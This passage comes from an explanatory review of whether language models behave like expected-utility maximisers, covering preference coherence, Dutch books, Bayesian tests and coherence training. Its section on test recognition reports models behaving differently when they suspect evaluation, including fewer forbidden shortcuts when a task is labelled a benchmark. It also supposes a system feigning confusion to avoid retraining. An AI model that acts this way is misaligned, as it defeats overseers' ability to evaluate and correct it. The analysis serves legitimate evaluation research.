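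The models may still not have believed in the sponsor. An appeal to work hard can succeed whether or not the sponsor exists, while a promise of funding should motivate only a model that believes it. The models wrote worse when winning would supposedly do harm, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But their training to avoid harmful requests could have had this effect without any belief about the sponsor.

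By contrast, Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about a grader changed what a late version of o3 did. The results may differ because Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model with thousands of documents instead of stating them in one prompt. Another possible reason is that they measured which of two actions the model took, whereas Zhou and Ackerman measured how well a model did a single task.

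Other evidence suggests that a model's preferences predict what it chooses or recommends better than how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time when they could answer freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* found that rankings derived from chat questions only sometimes predicted models' behaviour in other situations.

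Preferences may also fail to carry over from questions to choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the last round of several games. Nothing comes after the last round, so a wrong prediction cannot be due to how far ahead the model was planning. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would get for itself. Errors about the partner's money and the effect on the environment varied by game and model.

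These results are a problem for anyone who wants to use a fitted utility function to forecast what a model will do. Models might still have goals that a different kind of test could reveal. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

### Betting against a model

If a model's answers are incoherent, someone may be able to profit from them. Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could construct money pumps from models' circular preferences and Dutch books from their probabilities. They also proposed ways to repair the answers afterwards.

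In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much a trader could profit from models' incoherent probabilities. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave 40.00% to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% to a rise of up to one, and 81.67% to the two ranges together. At these odds, a trader can buy $1 tickets on the two separate ranges for 78.33 cents in total and sell a $1 ticket on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the return, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1% of the $3 staked.

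They calculated the best such set of bets for each model. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. It rose when the questions had more logical connections, such as those about two stocks together. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. But coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

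This test concerns only probabilities, and much of the other evidence concerns only preferences, but expected utility requires an agent to combine the two. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices. But as of August 2026, Andrews had found no study that used finite-choice tests like Echenique and Saito's to check whether a language model's choices fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function.

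### Random errors are a different kind of incoherence

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) also measures what it calls incoherence, but in a different sense. It divides a model's error into bias, which is a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, which is inconsistency from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance.

Its measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer to a question is A, a model that always answers C has an error-incoherence of zero, while one that picks at random has a much higher score.

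The paper examines whether more capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. It finds that models' errors become more random the longer they reason and act, even among tasks of similar difficulty. In an artificial setting, variance also came to account for most of the error as models grew larger.

This need not conflict with findings that larger or reasoning models satisfy the axioms better. An agent's choices can have no variance and still be circular, as when it always chooses tea over coffee, coffee over milk, and milk over tea. Choices that follow the logit rule do vary, even though they come from a single utility function. Error-incoherence also applies only to questions with a right answer, and whether a model should prefer a parrot to a car is not such a question.

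The share of error due to variance can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.03, that share rises from 25% to 60%.

### What is the agent?

All these tests combine several answers to check whether one agent could have given them all. It is usually clear which answers belong together when the subject is a person, but with a language model, the agent could be the trained model as a whole, a character it is playing, or a single conversation.

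Mazeika and colleagues' results are some evidence for treating the whole model as the agent. They sampled the answers independently, so the consistency cannot have come from earlier answers influencing later ones. But they also found that utilities became more similar across developers as models got larger, which they suggest is due to overlapping training data. The shared ranking may therefore reflect opinions common in that data more than goals particular to any one model.

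Other results suggest that the character a model plays matters more. Tak and colleagues found that a model told to act mildly afraid never gambled, however good the odds. When told to act angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble's average payout was lower than the guaranteed sum. These answers contradict one another if they all belong to one agent, but the frightened and angry characters may each have fairly consistent preferences if they are separate agents. But the emotional prompts made the answers slightly less consistent with the axioms.

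Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role. This is sensible, but a role does not guarantee consistency. Andrews reports that models' choices satisfied GARP less often when Wen (2025) assigned them roles such as economist or biotechnology expert. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* tested whether the values a model expresses within one session correlate as people's do, and found that with standard prompts they did not.

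Whether a Dutch book shows incoherence also depends on what counts as the agent. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to the model in a separate session, because different users would ask questions that way. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance. A trader can give Bob 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, sell it to Alice for 60 cents, and gain 20 cents whatever the weather. Yet neither Alice nor Bob is incoherent. If each session is a separate agent, contradictory forecasts from two sessions may show only that the agents disagree.

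This distinction does little to help a company that uses one model in thousands of conversations, because the company pays for all the losses. It can reasonably treat the whole system as one agent when it measures how much it could lose to traders. A psychologist who wants to know whether anything in the system has stable goals may need to test each character or conversation separately.

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid a money pump by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, but it has to remember what it turned down. A language model can follow this policy within one conversation, but if its conversations share no memory, a trader can defeat the policy by making each offer in a new one.

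## How much observed behaviour should change one's confidence

Language models have passed many tests of transitivity but done worse on tests of whether a preference stays the same when the question is changed. A result supports the expected-utility model only if it is more likely when that model describes the system than when some rival account does. Counting passes and failures doesn't measure this, because a system with no stable goals might pass some of the tests almost as often as a system with stable goals.

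### Agents and tables of habits

One rival account is that a system acts from habit, with each kind of situation triggering a response, and never compares outcomes. The account to compare it with is a noisy expected-utility model, in which the system has a single utility function but sometimes picks the worse option by mistake.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built a formal version of this comparison. A triangle moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons and takes a best step except for occasional errors. Described as a device, it follows a table that gives a move for each combination of its last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are more than 100 trillion such tables. The observer starts by giving the two descriptions equal probability, watches the triangle move,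 and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent, given the moves) = P(moves if agent) ÷ (P(moves if agent) + P(moves if device)).

The result depends only on the *likelihood ratio*, which is P(moves if agent) divided by P(moves if device). A ratio of 3 turns even odds into odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

"Agent" has a weak meaning here. One part of the Go program AlphaGo plays well without searching ahead, and Orseau and colleagues note that describing it as wanting to win is much simpler than listing its internal numbers. A high ratio therefore supports the as-if reading of the model, but does not show that the system calculates expected utilities.

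To test the habit account, we also have to limit the habits by saying which cues they respond to. If a "device" can be any computer program, some devices will run an agent. Describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed amount of extra code, so the ratio in favour of the agent can never rise above a certain limit, however long the observer watches.

### Two examples with invented numbers

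Suppose we start at even odds and ask a system for ten sets of three choices. The maximiser account predicts that each set will be transitive 98% of the time. The habit account predicts 96%, because many simple habits, such as favouring whatever people praise most, also produce a consistent ranking. If all ten sets are transitive, the likelihood ratio is

(0.98 ÷ 0.96)¹⁰ ≈ 1.2.

If a maximiser would fail each test 2% of the time and a system that fits the rival account would fail 4% of the time, each pass is only weak evidence for maximisation. About ten passes raise the probability that the system is a maximiser from 50% to only 55%, and it would take almost 150 to reach odds of 20 to 1. A single failure halves the odds, which cancels about 34 passes.

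Now suppose we measure ten preferences in one setting and check whether each survives in another, such as when the system is writing a news article instead of answering a survey. The maximiser account predicts survival 95% of the time and the habit account 70%. Eight of the ten survive. The likelihood ratio is

(0.95⁸ × 0.05²) ÷ (0.70⁸ × 0.30²) ≈ 0.32,

so the probability that the system is a maximiser falls to about 24%. Most of the preferences survived, but the two failures matter more. Each survival multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while each failure divides them by six.

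This verdict depends heavily on how often we assume a maximiser makes mistakes:

| Survival rate predicted for a maximiser | Likelihood ratio after eight survivals in ten | Probability that the system is a maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 95% | 0.32 | 24% |
| 90% | 0.83 | 45% |
| 85% | 1.18 | 54% |
| 80% | 1.29 | 56% |

Someone who chooses the error rate after seeing the answers can turn evidence against the model into weak evidence for it. One remedy is to measure the rate separately, by repeating each question in the same setting and counting how often the answer changes. Another is to estimate preferences and decision errors together, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* does.

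Orseau and colleagues instead average over every error rate from 0% to 100%. In the example, this gives the maximiser a probability of 28%, but the average includes strange systems that nearly always choose the option they like less. If we average only over error rates up to 30%, the probability is 47%, so an observer with no better idea of the error rate has learned almost nothing.

The calculation also treats the ten tests as independent. If both failures came from one badly worded prompt and we count them as a single failure, the maximiser's probability rises to 66%. The calculation compares only two accounts. If a third account predicted survival 80% of the time and all three started out equally probable, the third would end at about 49% and the maximiser at 12%.

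Researchers have begun to test whether language models' preferences persist across settings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five language models. The models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture, either with no further context or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between two contexts.

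In a second experiment, on 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues, the broad order of the outcomes stayed mostly the same. But exchange rates, such as those between lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

Random error is a poor explanation for these results. The context had a much larger effect than rewording the prompt or changing how randomly the model picks its words. All five models also shifted in the same direction, ranking poorer countries higher in the video script and richer ones higher with no context. However, a set of choices can shift significantly without a preference reversing, so we cannot use the 37% in the calculation above. A maximiser whose utility depends on writing a convincing video script might also have good reason to answer differently.

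### Finding which assumption failed

That last possibility would mean that a linking assumption is false, since the answers would not express the model's own preferences. The axioms yield predictions about choices only when combined with linking and auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the axioms or assumptions is wrong.

How much a failed test counts against the axioms depends on how sure we were of the test's other assumptions. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a system roughly fits the axioms and, independently, an 80% chance that it understood the odds in our questions. If both are true, it fails our test 5% of the time, and otherwise it fails half the time. After a failure, our confidence that it fits the axioms should drop to 22%. If we had been 99% sure that it understood the odds, our confidence should drop to 10%, and if we had been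 only 60% sure, to 32%. A failure is therefore stronger evidence against the axioms if we first confirm that the system understands the odds.

An experimenter can locate the fault by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model ranks Peru above France in a video script but France above Peru with no context.

| What may be wrong | What to change | Result that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary assumption: the model has no habit of picking the first option | Only the order of the countries | The answer follows the position |
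| Auxiliary assumption: errors are rare | Nothing, and repeat the question in each setting | The answer varies as much within a setting as between settings |
| Linking assumption: the answer expresses the model's own preference | Keep the script, but ask the model which country it would pick, outside the script | The reversal disappears |
| Linking assumption: the outcomes are the same in both settings | Tell the model that its answer will have the same use in both | The reversal disappears |
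| Axioms: the model has one ranking of the countries | All of the above | The reversal remains and recurs predictably |

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* relies on the first assumption in the table. It infers that a model is indifferent when each answer gets half the probability, which is valid only if the model does not favour the first option. The study treats the axioms as restrictions to test because nothing in the architecture of a language model guarantees them.

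Changing one thing at a time can miss faults that appear only under a combination of conditions. A model may favour the first option only when it is close to indifferent, so an experimenter who tests for this bias with very unequal options will not find it.

Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows how controls can narrow the possible explanations for a result. Promising a highly ranked outcome did not produce clearly better writing, but an appeal to work hard did in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so insensitive tasks or judges cannot explain the promise's lack of effect. They also compared features such as length and vocabulary. The appeal changed many of these, while the promise had no clear effect on any.

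Two remaining assumptions could be wrong: the auxiliary assumption that the models believed the promise, and the linking assumption that survey answers reveal what a model will work for. The experiment did not test any of the four axioms, so its result provides little direct evidence about them. To find out which assumption is wrong, someone could repeat the experiment with models trained to believe in the sponsor, using training documents like those of Højmark and colleagues.

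Which assumption to question also depends on the purpose. When a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same problem, Andrews counts this as a violation of the axioms. This makes sense for a developer who wants reliable answers, since users will word their questions in many ways. A researcher looking for stable goals would first ask whether the model understood both wordings.

### Systems that recognise tests

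All of this assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives reason to doubt this. It reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

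A model can consider whether it is being tested without answering correctly or acting on the answer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the institute, examined both how inclined models are to distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do it. The evidence on how this affects their behaviour is mixed.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well only for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Results improved substantially when a model was correctly told what the test measured, and worsened substantially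 when the description was wrong.

An informal experiment found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of attempts with a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also hinted at what the test measured.

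Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 found signs that test awareness had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A system's ability to recognise a test weakens the test if it brings the two accounts' predictions closer together. In the example about settings, ten survivals in ten would favour the maximiser account by 21 to 1. But suppose a system of habits recognises the test 90% of the time and then answers as consistently as a maximiser. The habit account would predict survival 92.5% of the time instead of 70%, and the same ten survivals would favour the maximiser account by only 1.3 to 1.

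If a system recognises a test of consistency, its failures lose less of their value as evidence than its passes do. A system that tries to pass and still contradicts itself probably contradicts itself elsewhere too. This doesn't hold if the system has a reason to look confused, as it might if its developers would retrain it for showing a clear set of goals.

A change in behaviour during tests can be evidence about whether an agent is maximising or acting from habit. A maximiser's behaviour should depend on what will follow from the test, whereas a habit may be triggered by anything that looks like a test. An experimenter could keep the signs of a test fixed and vary whether anyone will act on the result. If the behaviour stays the same, it looks more like a habit. Researchers can also rely less on tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses test awareness as an issue for fixed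 tests, and describes monitoring during training and real use as additional sources of evidence.

### From present systems to later ones

Even an accurate measurement of today's systems may not apply to later ones, which may be larger, reason for longer and remember more. A trend is better evidence than a single result, but the trend we see depends on what we measure.

Larger models have formed fewer circular preferences, and models that reason before answering have satisfied the axioms more often. However, preferences may be becoming less stable across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues found significant differences between contexts in 15 of 60 comparisons for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and in 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they rank as the most sensitive to context. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it comes from five models that differ in many ways. Differences between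 contexts are also more likely to be significant when a model answers more consistently within each context, even if its preferences shift no further than another model's.

Reasoning does not remove every departure from expected utility either. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. Even when it reasoned first, the model strongly preferred the known chance. A maximiser could do the same if it thought the unknown chance was below 50%. One could rule this out by offering a bet on red and a bet on black, both on a draw from the same unknown mix of the two colours. A maximiser cannot think that both colours have a chance below 50%, so it should not reject both bets in favour of the one with the known chance.

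The shape of a trend matters as much as its direction. Suppose three generations of a system violate an axiom in 16%, 8% and 4.5% of choices, with a margin of error of one percentage point. Given that margin, the rate could be halving each generation or levelling off at 3%. After three more generations, it would be about 0.5% if it is halving and about 3.1% if it is levelling off. If violations are independent, a plan with a hundred choices would then have a 61% chance of containing none in the first case and 4% in the second.

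A trend would support extrapolation better if it held among models of different sizes from one family, all trained the same way, and if it also held on measures such as effort and stability across settings. Knowing the cause would also help. If reasoning makes models more consistent because it lets them notice conflicts between their choices, then giving the same model more time to reason should reduce violations further, including on questions that arithmetic cannot settle. The best support would be a forecast of the next model's violation rate, published before anyone had tested that model, which is the kind of prediction Ngo asked for.

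### Training models to be coherent

Developers might also break the trend deliberately. Andrews proposes measuring how far a model's answers violate the axioms and using the result as a penalty in training. A program generates choice problems and calculates the penalty from the model's answers. Nobody has to supply the right answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the model's answers are consistent with one another.

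Andrews describes three penalties, including one for probabilities and one for purchases. The penalty for probabilities is the largest guaranteed profit from a Dutch book, as a share of the stake. The penalty for purchases is 1 minus the efficiency index, which relies on Afriat's theorem. Andrews proves that the index almost always detects a violation of GARP if prices vary randomly and the model always spends its whole budget.

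The third penalty concerns choices under uncertainty and uses Echenique and Saito's test, which checks whether an agent buys larger payoffs where they cost more. Andrews counts a pair of payoffs only if the larger one, multiplied by a number e between 0 and 1, is still bigger than the smaller one. The penalty is 1 minus the highest e at which the choices pass. The agent that bought the weather tickets gets no penalty under GARP, which its purchases satisfy, but it fails Echenique and Saito's test. That failure depends on comparing $2 with $1 and $8 with $4. These pairs no longer count when e falls to 0.5, so the third penalty is 0.5.

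If a developer trains a model to give coherent answers to certain kinds of problem, its passing a test on those kinds of problem is weak evidence about whether intelligence or ordinary training pushes systems towards expected utility. The model would probably pass whether or not they do, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A model that relies on a large set of habits could also learn to answer those kinds of problem coherently and still fail on others.

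Better evidence about ordinary training comes from cases where nobody rewards coherence directly. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training models to forecast events more accurately also made their forecasts more consistent with one another. This supports the idea that pressure to perform well can produce some coherence as a by-product. The result concerns probabilities, though, and preferences can't be checked against events as forecasts can.

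Passing would also not show that a model's goals are good. Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom with terrible probabilities and a terrible utility function. A model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is to deceive them could both receive a penalty of zero. The penalty could even remove something useful, such as the incomplete preferences that might make AI systems accept being switched off.

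### What would count as strong evidence

If an observation has a 60% chance under one account and a 3% chance under the other, it moves even odds to about 95% in one step. The following observations could come close to this in favour of the expected-utility model, if the system had received no training in coherence:

- Utilities measured in one setting predict choices between gambles with new odds in a very different setting, and do so better than a list of cues or a mixture of rankings.
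- When an experimenter blocks the system's usual way of reaching an outcome, it finds an unfamiliar one, and it accepts higher costs for outcomes with higher measured utilities.
- In real use, with no sign of a test, the system works harder as its effort makes a greater difference to the chance of a valued outcome, by roughly the amount that its utilities imply.
- Its choices across many overlapping budgets fit one set of probabilities and one utility function, when a system of habits would very probably have failed.

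These would count strongly against it:

- A detail that has nothing to do with the outcomes reverses the system's preferences in a predictable way, and the reversal persists when the system has time to reason and shows that it understands the options.
- The system goes on taking an action after it has learned, and can correctly report, that the action no longer leads to the outcome it seemed to want.
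- A rival account with no more adjustable parts, fixed in advance, predicts new choices much better across several kinds of task.
- Preferences reverse just as often in more capable successors, even when the stakes are high and the successors make far fewer mistakes of other kinds.
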